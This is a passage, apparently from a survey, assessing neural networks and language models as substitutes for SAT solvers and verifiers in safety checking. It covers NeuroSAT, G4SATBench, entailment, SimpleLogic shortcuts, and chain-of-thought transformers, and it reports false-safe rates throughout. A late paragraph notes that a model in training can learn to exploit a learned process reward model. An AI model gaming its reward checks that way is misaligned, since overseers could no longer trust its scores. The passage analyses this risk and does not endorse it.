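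This result is impressive because nobody programmed the network to search, but it is much worse as a safety check than the result at 40 variables. If the network outputs UNSAT whenever it finds no solution, as it nearly always did on the smaller formulas, it would pass about three quarters of the unsafe designs even with the extra rounds.

Selsam and colleagues also tested the network on problems unlike its training data. They generated 600 small random graphs, averaging ten nodes and seventeen edges, and asked twelve questions about each, such as whether its nodes can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Written as SAT formulas, these 7,200 problems had on average more than two and a half times as many clauses as the 40-variable formulas. MiniSat found 4,888 of them satisfiable. NeuroSAT ran for 512 rounds and produced a correct solution for 85% of those. Survey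 propagation, a message-passing method that physicists designed by hand, solved none of them on its own.

This is good evidence that NeuroSAT learned a search procedure and not just the quirks of one generator. However, it failed to find solutions for about 730 satisfiable problems. Selsam and colleagues left out the 2,312 unsatisfiable problems, so the experiment doesn't measure how reliable an UNSAT verdict is on these kinds of formulas.

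### NeuroUNSAT and planted contradictions

Selsam and colleagues then trained the same architecture on formulas where looking for a contradiction was the easier strategy. Each unsatisfiable formula contained one of three unsat cores, which are contradictory sets of clauses, here with three to nine clauses each. Two of the cores encode the pigeonhole principle by requiring two pigeons to fit into one hole, or three into two holes, without sharing. The satisfiable formulas contained the same cores with one literal negated, which removed the contradiction.

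The resulting network, NeuroUNSAT, classified all the test formulas correctly. It predicted UNSAT with high confidence, which NeuroSAT never did, and in 98% of cases the literals in the core formed their own cluster.

Recognising a known core is a sound way to prove a formula UNSAT, because adding clauses to a contradiction can't remove it. An ordinary program that searched for exact copies of the three cores would be sound on every formula, though it would raise a false alarm on any unsatisfiable formula that contains none of them. But nobody has shown that NeuroUNSAT matches the cores exactly. A score of 100% on formulas that contain either a core or its altered twin doesn't show how the network treats other near-copies. Selsam and colleagues do not expect it to recognise arbitrary cores. As far as they know, it has memorised specific subgraphs, and they see no evidence that it has learned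 a general procedure for proving UNSAT.

The clusters could still be useful. If they contain the right literals, an exact solver can concentrate on the clauses with those literals and write a proof that a checker can verify.

### G4SATBench and the value of a hard test set

NeuroSAT's scores come from one kind of random formula. Li, Guo and Si built *G4SATBench* (released in 2023, revised in 2024) to compare networks on seven families of formulas at three levels of difficulty. SR formulas are the twin pairs from the NeuroSAT work, and 3-SAT formulas are random with three literals per clause. Two families, CA and PS, imitate statistical features of industrial formulas, and the other three encode graph problems. Easy SR formulas have 10 to 40 variables, medium ones 40 to 200, and hard ones 200 to 400. The labels come from the exact solver CaDiCaL, and each easy or medium training set has 80,000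 pairs.

The table gives NeuroSAT's accuracy in predicting satisfiability, with a separate network trained and tested on each set.

| Family | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| SR | 96.0% | 78.0% |
| 3-SAT | 96.3% | 84.9% |
| CA | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| PS | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| Clique | 97.9% | 89.4% |
| Dominating set | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Vertex cover | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The 96% on easy SR formulas is higher than the original 85% mainly because the easy test set includes formulas with as few as ten variables, while Selsam and colleagues tested only formulas with 40. Accuracy falls to 78% on medium SR formulas. *G4SATBench* attributes the difficulty to the single literal that separates the twins. It doesn't separate these errors into missed violations and false alarms. Half the formulas are satisfiable, so if nearly all the errors were missed violations, the false-safe rate would be about 44%.

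The scores near 100% deserve some suspicion. NeuroSAT gives the right verdict on 99.6% of medium CA formulas. When Li and colleagues trained it to produce satisfying assignments for the same family, their best training method found one for only 71% of the satisfiable formulas. The verdicts therefore probably rest on something other than a solution, possibly on features set by the generator, which gives each CA formula 13 to 15 clauses per variable and clauses with either four or five literals.

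Clause length makes an enormous difference at that density. A random clause with four literals rules out one sixteenth of all assignments. With 120 variables and 14 clauses per variable, the average number of satisfying assignments is therefore

2^120 × (15/16)^1680 ≈ 10^−11,

so almost no such formula is satisfiable. A clause with five literals rules out only one thirty-second, and the average rises to about 10^13. A high average doesn't guarantee that each formula has a solution, but a network could probably get most of the labels right by measuring clause length. This shortcut would be useless for checking a train door.

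Accuracy on other families supports this suspicion. NeuroSAT and a second graph network usually predicted satisfiability poorly for families they had not trained on. Networks trained on the SR pairs, which have the fewest shortcuts, transferred better than the rest. Both networks also did poorly on formulas larger than those in training, but relatively well on smaller ones. A surrogate is needed more for large formulas, because exact solvers already handle small ones.

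### Whether the networks learn clause learning

Modern solvers get much of their power from recording a new clause after each contradiction. *G4SATBench* tests whether networks learn to do something similar. Li and colleagues ran CaDiCaL on each formula and added to the formula as many as 1,000 of the clauses CaDiCaL had learned. The added clauses don't change whether the formula is satisfiable, but with them an exact solver needs only a few steps to reach the answer.

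A NeuroSAT trained on ordinary medium SR formulas scored 78.0% on the original formulas and only 84.6% on these enlarged ones, even though it was given most of the proof. When Li and colleagues trained the network on enlarged formulas instead, it scored 100%. They conclude that networks trained in the ordinary way may not implicitly learn the solver's method.

The 100% figure is harder to interpret because the added clauses may reveal the label, since only a solver's record of an unsatisfiable formula leads to a contradiction. In any case, a surrogate that needs these clauses saves no time, because someone has to run the exact solver to get them.

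Li and colleagues also tried to build information from the solver into the network before training it on verdicts. They pretrained it to give each formula and its enlarged version similar internal vectors. This pretraining changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in either direction.

The method the networks learn looks more like greedy local search. Li and colleagues decoded an assignment from the vectors at every round and counted the clauses it failed to satisfy. The networks changed many variables at first and quickly reduced the number of unsatisfied clauses, then made fewer and fewer changes. Some got stuck on an assignment that left a clause unsatisfied. A network trained only to give verdicts behaved the same way, which agrees with what Selsam and colleagues saw in the votes.

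The benchmark also raises doubts about the speed advantage. On satisfiable medium SR formulas, a NeuroSAT trained to find assignments solved 37% and took about 8 milliseconds per formula, processing many at once on a graphics processor. CaDiCaL solved them all and took 14 milliseconds per formula. At these sizes, NeuroSAT would save the engineer about 6 milliseconds per formula but miss most of the violations.

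### A favourable case: random formulas with 600 variables

A network's speed matters more when the exact solver needs hours. Cameron, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning*, chose such formulas, using random 3-SAT with about 4.26 clauses per variable. Random 3-SAT formulas with few clauses are almost always satisfiable, and those with many almost never are. At the 4.26 ratio, half are satisfiable, and solving time grows exponentially with size. A formula with 100 variables takes about 10 milliseconds to solve, but one with 600 takes several hours.

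Cameron and colleagues compared NeuroSAT's architecture with what they call an exchangeable network, in which each layer combines the information about one literal in one clause with averages over the same variable, the same clause and the whole formula. Every layer has its own weights, and the network can't run for extra rounds. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the formula.

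One exchangeable network, trained only on 100-variable formulas, was right on 81% of 600-variable formulas. A network trained directly on 600-variable formulas reached 84%. Training on formulas that take milliseconds to label was therefore nearly as accurate as training on formulas that take hours. NeuroSAT's architecture, also trained on 100-variable formulas, reached only 68% on the 600-variable ones.

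This is the best result here for a surrogate that has to handle cases larger than those it was trained on, but a 19% error rate is far too high for a safety verdict. Cameron and colleagues report only overall accuracy. If the network errs at the same rate on safe and unsafe formulas, it would pass about one unsafe formula in five.

The way the network generalises is also a poor fit for verification. Cameron and colleagues found that its internal summaries of formulas vary less as the formulas get larger, and they conjecture that it has learned a quantity that becomes more stable with size, as many properties of large random graphs do. When they removed random clauses one at a time from an unsatisfiable formula, the summary moved gradually from the UNSAT region towards the SAT region. Satisfiability, however, changes when one particular clause is removed, and that clause is hard to locate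 from a summary built from averages. Formulas just before and after that removal are therefore a good place to look for small changes that cause errors.

All the formulas came from one random distribution, and accuracy differed greatly in early results on other distributions. Cameron and colleagues suggest using their network to help choose which exact solver to run on a formula. An error rate of 19% is tolerable for that use, because a bad choice wastes time but doesn't change the verdict.

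### Formulas with two levels

Some safety questions have the form "for everything the environment might do, does the controller have a safe response?" These questions are one level above SAT in the polynomial hierarchy. *Graph Neural Reasoning for 2-Quantified Boolean Formula Solvers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted NeuroSAT to formulas of this form. Each formula had eight variables for the environment and ten for the response, and the question was whether, for every setting of the eight, some setting of the ten satisfies all the clauses.

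On 600 pairs of new formulas, the networks did about as well as chance. One trained on 160 pairs got 52% of the false formulas and 50% of the true ones right. Another, trained on 40 pairs, was perfect on its training set but got 32% of the false formulas and 68% of the true ones right on the test set. Yang and colleagues also trained networks to find a setting of the environment's variables that defeats every response. On new formulas, these networks found a complete correct setting only 5% or 6% of the time.

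Yang and colleagues conjecture that such networks are unlikely to reason about unsatisfiability. These formulas require that reasoning for either verdict. To confirm that a setting defeats the controller, for instance, a solver must show that no response works, which is an UNSAT problem. Their experiment is weak evidence for the conjecture, though it may be right. NeuroSAT had millions of training formulas and these networks had at most 640, so a shortage of data could explain the result just as well. The task is also tiny, since 18 variables have only 262,144 joint settings, and a short program can try them all.

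### More computing at test time

In 2025, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues returned to NeuroSAT's most promising property, its ability to improve by running longer. Their paper *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* describes networks that directly output a value for each variable. A formula counts as UNSAT if the network fails to find a satisfying assignment, so the network is automatically right on every unsatisfiable formula. A network that never found a solution would still score 50% on a balanced test.

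Under this rule, the false-safe rate is the share of satisfiable formulas that the network fails to solve. The table shows results for one network, trained on SR formulas with 3 to 40 variables, on increasingly large test formulas. Half the formulas in each test set are satisfiable, and the network runs for at most 100 rounds.

| Variables | Overall accuracy | Satisfiable formulas solved | False-safe rate | Share of "safe" verdicts that are wrong |
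|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 89.5% | 79.0% | 21.0% | 17% |
| 100 | 74.2% | 48.3% | 51.7% | 34% |
| 200 | 58.5% | 17.0% | 83.0% | 45% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 3.0% | 97.0% | 49% |

At 400 variables, the network labels almost every formula safe. Its overall accuracy of 51.5% is close to that of random guessing, but it catches only 3% of the unsafe formulas, while random guessing would catch half. Training on larger formulas helps considerably. A network trained on formulas with 10 to 100 variables solved 36.5% of the satisfiable (unsafe) 400-variable formulas, but its false-safe rate was still 63.5%.

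Running the network for more rounds and restarting it from new random vectors both improve accuracy. On formulas with 40 variables, doing both raised overall accuracy from 84% to 93%, so the false-safe rate fell from about 32% to 14%. The gains were smaller on larger formulas.

Repeated failure to find a solution can be evidence of UNSAT if each attempt has a known chance of success. Uwe Schöning proved in 1999 that a short random walk over the assignments solves any satisfiable 3-SAT formula with n variables with a probability of roughly (3/4)^n or more. For 40 variables this is about one in 100,000, so if a formula is satisfiable, the chance that a million walks all fail is well under 1%. The bound holds for each individual formula. Nobody has proved anything similar for a trained network, so five failed runs give an engineer no probability that a particular design is safe. Schöning's method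 can't practically provide one for large formulas either, because at 400 variables the guaranteed chance per walk is about one in 10^50.

Mojžíšek and colleagues also examined what the network computes. The variables' vectors start at random and gradually form two clusters, while the number of unsatisfied clauses falls quickly at first and then slowly. The researchers compare this process to an approximate method for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. The method lets each variable take intermediate values, improves them step by step, and rounds them to true or false at the end.

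This explains the weakness on UNSAT especially well. In an SR pair, the unsatisfiable formula always has an assignment that breaks only one clause, the fewest possible. At 40 variables, the network found such an assignment for 95.6% of the unsatisfiable formulas. But it can also get stuck with one broken clause on a satisfiable formula, and nothing in its procedure tests whether a better assignment exists.

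### Where networks stand in 2026

Newer networks are much better than NeuroSAT at finding solutions, but the main 2026 comparisons no longer test UNSAT verdicts. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) score only the assignments that a network finds. They explain that some earlier networks had classified graphs as colourable with too few colours, and requiring an assignment avoids such errors.

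Their training formulas are random, with 16 to 256 variables and either three or four literals per clause. NeuroSAT did very poorly when trained with supervision, so they report results for a version trained without labels, using a penalty on unsatisfied clauses. They compare it with QuerySAT, a later network that tests its current assignment as it runs, and with focused Metropolis search, a hand-designed method similar to WalkSAT.

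| Method | Solved, three literals | Solved, four literals | Seconds at 1,024 variables, three literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% | 14.6 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% | 134.4 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98% | 95.2% | 1.8 |

The percentages cover formulas with up to 256 variables and slightly overstate every method's performance, because a formula counts as satisfiable only if at least one of the methods solved it. The handwritten search found more solutions than either network and was faster. The gap widened on formulas larger than those in training, where the networks did worse and the handwritten methods stayed stable. Skenderi and colleagues point out that earlier work mostly used formulas with three literals per clause, where the difference is smallest.

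Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, narrowed this gap in October with a network of about 65,000 weights, fewer than a sixth as many as NeuroSAT. One version commits to values for some variables, tests every clause as it goes, and restarts when its choices conflict. On the same benchmark it solved 95.6% of the satisfiable formulas with three literals per clause and 72.9% of those with four, ahead of both older networks but behind the handwritten search. On *G4SATBench*'s medium SR formulas it solved 72.5%, nearly double NeuroSAT's 37%.

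Larger formulas remain difficult for these networks. Salvatori and colleagues trained networks on medium SR formulas and tested them on hard ones, which have 200 to 400 variables. NeuroSAT solved 5% of the hard formulas, and the version that tests clauses solved 12%. Another version, which makes 64 runs with random noise and keeps the one it scores highest, solved 27%. CaDiCaL solves every satisfiable formula in that benchmark.

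The version that tests clauses either finds a correct assignment or runs out of time, so any violation it reports is real, a guarantee that NeuroSAT's bare verdicts lack. But every formula in these tests is satisfiable, so the tests provide no evidence about safe systems. If an engineer treated a timeout as a "safe" verdict, they would wrongly accept 88% of the unsafe formulas in the hard SR set with this version and 73% with the 64-run version.

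Industrial formulas are likely to be harder still. Some in the SAT Competition have over ten million variables and clauses, far more than these networks have handled. Peltonen and Wattenhofer also found that industrial formulas often require more expressive power than random ones. Salvatori and colleagues propose using their networks to guide exact solvers, including on formulas from verification. *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers* (2026) notes that a solver guided this way keeps its guarantees.

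## Networks trained on provers' labels and solvers' written steps

Engineers often want to know whether a statement A entails a statement B, meaning that B is true in every situation where A is true. For example, the two rules for the train door entail that the train never moves with its door open. A SAT solver checks this by testing the formula "A and not B". The entailment holds if the formula is UNSAT; otherwise, the satisfying assignment is a counterexample. A network that wrongly reports an entailment therefore gives a false "safe" verdict.

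### Entailment in formulas of growing size

In *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018) trained networks on 100,000 pairs of formulas labelled by MiniSat. Every formula appeared in one true entailment and one false one, so a network could not score well by looking at only one formula in a pair. The training formulas had up to 10 variables and 10 logical operators, and the test sets included formulas with many more of both.

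The table gives accuracy for three of the networks. The LSTM reads a formula as a string of symbols, the TreeLSTM follows its bracket structure, and Evans and colleagues designed the PossibleWorldNet for this task. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test set | Variables | Operators per formula | LSTM | TreeLSTM | PossibleWorldNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–10 | 1–10 | 68.3% | 77.8% | 98.6% |
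| Hard | 5–10 | 15–20 | 58.1% | 74.2% | 96.7% |
| Big | 1–20 | 10–30 | 61.1% | 74.2% | 93.9% |
| Massive | 20–26 | 20–30 | 52.7% | 59.3% | 73.4% |

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, scored 56.8% on the easy set, slightly below the 57.1% scored by a baseline that ignored the order of the symbols.

The PossibleWorldNet is much better because its design follows the definition of entailment. It draws up to 256 random vectors, which represent possible situations, and evaluates both formulas, A and B, in each one. It then multiplies the results, so a single situation in which A looks true and B looks false is enough to reject the claim that A entails B.

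This is close to trying random assignments and looking for a counterexample. Evans and colleagues estimate that a program that tried 256 random assignments would find a counterexample about 97% of the time on the hard set, almost the same as the network's accuracy. On the massive set, 256 is 0.03% of the average number of possible assignments. If the network works by sampling, its mistakes will mostly be missed counterexamples, which are false "safe" verdicts. The paper doesn't separate these from false "unsafe" verdicts, but if all the errors on the massive set were false "safe" verdicts, the false-safe rate would be 53%.

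### The same logic sampled in two ways

Larger formulas can cause distribution shift, but a network can also fail on problems of the same size, in the same logic, that were generated differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using a very simple logic called SimpleLogic. A problem consists of facts ("Alice is happy"), rules ("if happy and careful, then kind") and a query ("Is Alice kind?"). The answer is yes if the facts and rules prove the query. An ordinary program can find the answer quickly, even on long problems, by applying the rules to the known facts until nothing new follows.

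They used BERT, a language model from 2018, and first proved that it was large enough for the task by working out weights that make the first layer read the problem and each later layer apply one round of rules. This hand-built version solved every problem that needed ten rounds or fewer.

They then trained ordinary BERT models on 560,000 problems produced in one of two ways. Rule-priority sampling draws facts and rules at random, then computes which statements they prove. Label-priority sampling randomly labels each statement as provable or not, then draws facts and rules consistent with those labels. Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, and the labels are always correct.

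Accuracy depended on how many rounds of rules a problem needed:

| Training problems | Test problems | 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

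Training on both kinds of problem brought accuracy on each close to 100%. Zhang and colleagues then changed label-priority sampling slightly, so that provable statements tended to have more alternative proofs, and accuracy at six rounds fell to 55.2%. This change would not have affected a network that had learned to apply the rules of logic, because those rules were the same in every test.

### A shortcut that comes from logic itself

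Part of the explanation is that BERT was counting rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules have more provable statements. In the rule-priority data, the answer was yes for about half of the problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. A network can score well by answering "proved" more often when the list of rules is long. This bias is unsafe because it would make a false "proved" verdict more likely for a long specification.

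To test whether BERT relied on this count, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rule-priority data, in which the number of rules, up to 80, did not help predict the answer. The original network's accuracy at six rounds dropped from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced data. A network trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on label-priority problems at six rounds, up from 57.3%, but was still far from applying the rules correctly.

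Other shortcuts remained, and removing them all is impractical. Balancing yes and no answers at each number of rules up to 80 meant generating ten times as many problems and discarding most of them. Going up to 110 rules would have taken over a hundred times as many. The number of facts and the average rule length also help predict the answer, and combining these features makes the prediction more accurate. The answer is yes for 90.8% of the rule-priority problems with 15 facts, and for 99.1% of those that also have 58 rules and a certain average rule length.

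Yehuda and colleagues' networks probably exploited traces left when labelled examples were rewritten, which a more carefully designed generator could avoid. The link between the number of rules and provability is harder to avoid because it follows from the definition of a proof, so it will appear in almost any collection of problems that nobody has deliberately balanced.

### A transformer that writes out its search

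BERT has to answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Modern language models can first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each new token (a word or symbol) depends on all the earlier ones, so the text serves as working memory. This removes one obstacle that Chen and Yang saw for graph networks, which have a fixed number of nodes to store intermediate results.

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, proved that a transformer can decide 3-SAT by writing out its steps. For any limit of p variables and c clauses, they describe a seven-layer transformer that gives the right verdict on every formula within the limit. The steps are guesses, deductions and backtracking, much as in an exact solver, but the transformer doesn't learn new clauses.

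The transformer stores each clause as a list of 2p numbers, one for each possible literal, with a 1 for every literal in the clause and 0 elsewhere. It stores its current assignment as a similar list, with a 1 for every literal that is not yet false. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the number of literals in the clause that could still be true. If the total is 0, the clause has failed and there is a contradiction. If it is 1 and the clause isn't already satisfied, the remaining literal must be true, which is unit propagation. The transformer does this for all the clauses in a single pass and then picks its next token by a fixed list of priorities:

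- If the assignment satisfies every clause, it writes SAT.
- If there is a contradiction and it has made a guess, it backtracks.
- If there is a contradiction and it has made no guesses, it writes UNSAT.
- If a literal is forced, it writes that literal.
- Otherwise it guesses a value for another variable.

For the train door, it could write "m, o, l, UNSAT", because the clauses force all three values and no guess is needed.

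The transformer may have to write a very long text, up to p × 2^(p+1) tokens for a problem with p variables. Roughly speaking, this is because a full tree of guesses about the variables has just under 2^(p+1) nodes, and each may take up to p tokens. The limit is about 42 million tokens for 20 variables and about 2.5 × 10^32 for 100. The result doesn't guarantee a short answer, so it doesn't conflict with the belief that P ≠ NP.

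Typical formulas need far less text. Pan and colleagues wrote a tool that turns a program into transformer weights, and used it to build the network for formulas with up to 20 variables and 88 clauses. The network gave the right verdict on all 102,000 random formulas they tried. The longest texts stayed below 8p × 2^(0.08p) tokens, where p is the number of variables, or about 485 tokens for 20 variables.

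This network is sound and complete up to its size limit, but only because people worked out its weights from a known algorithm instead of training it on data.

### Why one set of weights fits one size

Each size limit needs its own transformer, partly because of how attention works. A transformer uses attention to look up earlier tokens. It scores every token and takes an average weighted toward the tokens with higher scores. To detect a contradiction, the network needs to single out the one clause that has failed. But softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, never gives any token a weight of exactly zero, so all the other clauses also contribute to the average.

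A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose the right clause scores one point more than each of the other c − 1 clauses, and the network multiplies all scores by a factor β before applying softmax. The right clause then gets the share

1 / (1 + (c − 1)e^(−β))

of the total weight. With β = 5, this is 63% for 88 clauses but only 13% for 1,000. A larger β would restore the share, but β is built into the weights. Whatever value the designer picks, a long enough formula will drown out the clause that matters.

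Pan and colleagues saw this in their own network. With β at 17.5 or above, it was right on every formula in their hardest test sets, which consisted of pairs differing in one literal. At lower values it made mistakes, and more of them on formulas with more variables. The network is also limited by the length of its lists, which have 2p entries, so one built for 20 variables cannot handle a formula with 21.

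### Training on the steps

BERT's failure on SimpleLogic showed that training does not always find such weights. Pan and colleagues trained small language models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, on the written steps of a solver. Each training set had 500,000 formulas, with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables. They generated the formulas in near-identical pairs, purely at random, or at random with some literals much more common than others, then tested every model on all three kinds.

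This time, changing the generator hardly mattered. On 6 to 10 variables, verdict accuracy was at least 99.88% for every combination of training and test data. On 11 to 15 variables, it ranged from 99.11% to 99.89%. Copying the steps therefore seems to protect much better against this kind of distribution shift than copying the verdict. But the comparison with BERT is loose, because the logic, the models and the generators all differ. The formulas are also tiny, since 15 variables have only 32,768 possible assignments.

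The steps were less reliable than the verdicts. Pan and colleagues checked whether every token followed the rules of the search. The worst result came from a model trained on the skewed formulas and tested on the near-identical pairs. Its verdicts were right 99.81% of the time, but only 86.06% of its texts were free of illegal steps. In roughly one case in seven, it reached the right verdict through an invalid argument.

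An ordinary program can check the steps, which makes this less of a problem for safety. A text that follows the rules all the way to UNSAT is a proof, and therefore a certificate. If an engineer discarded every text with an illegal step, the remaining "safe" verdicts would all be true, whatever the size of the formula.

The models trained on formulas with 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables got much worse as soon as the formulas had more variables than any in training. Unfamiliar names can't be the reason, because Pan and colleagues shuffled the variable names during training so that all 20 appeared. They conclude that the models had not learned a general method for solving SAT.

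It is unclear how many of these failures were dangerous, because the published accuracy doesn't distinguish a wrong UNSAT from a text that ran out of space before reaching a verdict.

### Language models without tools

General-purpose language models are not trained specifically to copy a SAT solver, but anyone can give one a formula and ask whether it is satisfiable. Most published tests cover models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are considerably stronger, so the formula sizes at which the older ones failed are not today's limits. The kinds of error the older models made are more informative.

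Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested twelve models, of which OpenAI's GPT-5 was the strongest. For each formula size, they took 70 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas and made each satisfiable with one small edit, usually flipping or replacing a literal. A model scored a point only if it was right about both the original and the edited formula. This is much stricter than measuring accuracy, since a model that always answers SAT is 50% accurate but gets no pair right.

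GPT-5 was right about both formulas in 79% of pairs with 25 variables. It must therefore have recognised at least 79% of the satisfiable formulas, so its false-safe rate was at most 21%. With 50 variables the score fell to 35%, but only about a fifth of the runs finished before timing out. At 25 variables and above, the other models had accuracies of around 50%, and those not trained for extended reasoning usually got fewer than 20% of the pairs right. An exact solver can solve formulas of these sizes in milliseconds.

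Most of the models tended to answer SAT, even in a test where nearly all the formulas were unsatisfiable. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports the same tendency in the older Llama3-70B, which labeled 80% of unsatisfiable formulas SAT at the hardest levels. In a safety check, SAT means unsafe, so these errors are false alarms. NeuroSAT instead answered UNSAT until it found a solution.

A tendency to answer SAT is safer than a tendency to answer UNSAT, but an engineer can't count on a model having it. In Zhang, Chen and Chen's study, OpenAI's o1 answered UNSAT more often than the other leading models did. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, adding pressure to the prompt changed how often Llama3-70B wrongly answered SAT.

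The difficulty of 3-SAT is only part of the problem. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, used 2-SAT, in which every clause has at most two literals. A clause "a or b" means "if not a, then b", so a formula becomes a network of if-then links. It is unsatisfiable exactly when some variable leads through the links to its own negation and back again, which a short program can check very quickly. They gave seven openly available models the clauses in plain English, sometimes as statements about locked doors. The table shows how often three of the models recognised an unsatisfiable formula.

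| Clauses | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100.0% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 96.7% | 93.3% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 81.7% | 56.7% | 11.7% |
| 100 | 76.7% | 40.0% | 20.0% |

Each figure comes from only ten formulas, worded in six ways, and unfinished answers count as wrong.

On satisfiable formulas, the models were often right without having found a solution. In one family of formulas with 100 clauses, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.3-70B both answered SAT every time, but only 53.3% and 1.7% of their assignments, respectively, satisfied the formula. Measuring only the accuracy of the verdicts would hide these failures. Shuffling the clauses also changed the results significantly, whereas an exact solver gives the same verdict in any order. Accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points when Es-sebbani and colleagues had another language model rewrite the clauses as short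 stories.

Other tests gave similar results. Wei, Wu and colleagues turned SAT formulas into 2,100 logic puzzles for *SATBench*, and o4-mini, the strongest model they tested in 2025, was right on 65.0% of the hard unsatisfiable ones. In *SATQuest*, Zhao, Li and colleagues also found persistent weaknesses on the more complex problems. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) found that all the models it tested got worse on harder 3-SAT formulas, but that DeepSeek R1, unlike the others, showed signs of having learned the underlying reasoning.

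Newer models will probably handle larger formulas, but any that answer by writing out a search have the same exponential worst case as Pan and colleagues' transformer.

### Language models that run a solver

A language model with access to tools can translate a problem into a formula, run an exact solver on it and report the result, so it doesn't need to search for a solution itself. Hazra and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Language Models Reason?* that adding external reasoners considerably improved the models' performance. A model can also write a new solver, but that solver is only as sound as its code.

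When the model runs an established solver, the verdict on the formula is as reliable as the solver. The remaining danger is that the formula might not match the system. In the faulty train example, a locked door is open. If the model follows the ordinary rule and writes "not o", the solver will correctly prove that the formula is UNSAT, the proof will pass any checker, and the unsafe train will go into service.

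Zhang, Chen and Chen point out that translating a problem into constraints has always been the laborious part of using a solver. Somebody has to choose what to represent, write the constraints, and check that they mean what was intended. Language models are attractive because they appear to remove this work.

Es-sebbani and colleagues' stories give a rough idea of how small errors add up. A language model rewrote each clause as a paragraph, and another step then recovered the original clause from the text on the first attempt for 95.4% of clauses. If a translator got each clause right at that rate, independently of the others, it would translate a 50-clause specification without a mistake only about one time in ten. Some mismatches probably came from faults in the stories rather than in the reading, and current models may do better. Still, anyone who relies on this arrangement should measure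 the translation's accuracy separately.

### Reward models trained on formal labels

Formal tools can also supply training data for networks that judge informal reasoning. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually one written by a language model, as correct or incorrect. Developers use the scores to choose among solutions or to guide further training. People can label the steps for training, but this is expensive, and they often disagree.

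*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes FoVer, a method that uses formal tools to label solution steps. A language model writes solutions in formal notation, and the tools check each step separately. Z3, a solver that extends SAT solving to numbers and other kinds of data, checks solutions to logic problems, and the theorem prover Isabelle checks proofs about arithmetic word problems.

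For example, suppose the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and A, and the goal is to prove C. If the first step derives B from "A implies B" and A, it is labelled correct, because the solver finds that the premises and "not B" can't all be true. If the second step derives C from B and "A implies B", the solver finds an assignment in which both are true and C is false, so the step is labelled wrong even though C follows from the original premises.

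The training set had 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Kamoi and colleagues used it to train two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as reward models. They then tested the models on mathematical solutions in ordinary language, where people had marked the errors. The probability that a correct step gets a higher score than an incorrect one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen.

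These gains are substantial given that all the training examples were in formal notation. The improvement was smaller when the reward models were used to pick the best of seven solutions. The Qwen model's share of correct picks rose from 64.8% to 66.2% on average across four mathematics benchmarks.

These models are still far from sound as verifiers, though. The better one gives the higher score to the wrong step in about 14% of comparisons. The models can also penalize harmless steps. In one example, the trained Llama model marked down a step that rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which Kamoi and colleagues see as a possible side effect of training on strict formal labels. Z3 and Isabelle are exact only for steps written in a formal language they accept, so a reward model scoring a paragraph of English has no formal verdict to match.

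Later work has tried to bring the labels closer to the text. In *LeanPRM* (2026), Lean labels the steps of proofs written in ordinary language, and the reward model is never given a formal proof. Since Lean checks only formal code, each label is right only if the formal version matches the English. To provide the missing guarantees, *VeriBound* (2026) gives PAC-Bayesian bounds for reward models trained with formal tools. Like the PAC bounds described earlier, these limit the average error over a distribution, so they don't guarantee that any particular step is judged correctly.

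When reasoning is already formal, there is little reason to train a network to imitate the verifier. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a language model to write proofs, using Lean itself to mark the sound steps and the first one that fails. In most settings, this worked better than feedback only on whether the whole proof succeeded. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues for exact checks more generally, on the grounds that a process reward model is itself a learned verifier, which the model in training can learn to exploit.

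## Networks trained on model checkers for temporal logic

A SAT formula describes one fixed situation, such as a moving train with its door open. Many requirements concern what happens over time, and engineers check these with model checkers. Model checking is harder than SAT, so a fast neural network that could replace a model checker would be more useful than one that could replace a SAT solver.

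### Searching for a request that nobody answers

Linear temporal logic (LTL) makes statements about infinite runs of a system. It adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every point from now on", F means "now or at some later point", and "p U q" means that p holds until q does. The requirement that every request is eventually answered becomes

G(request → F grant).

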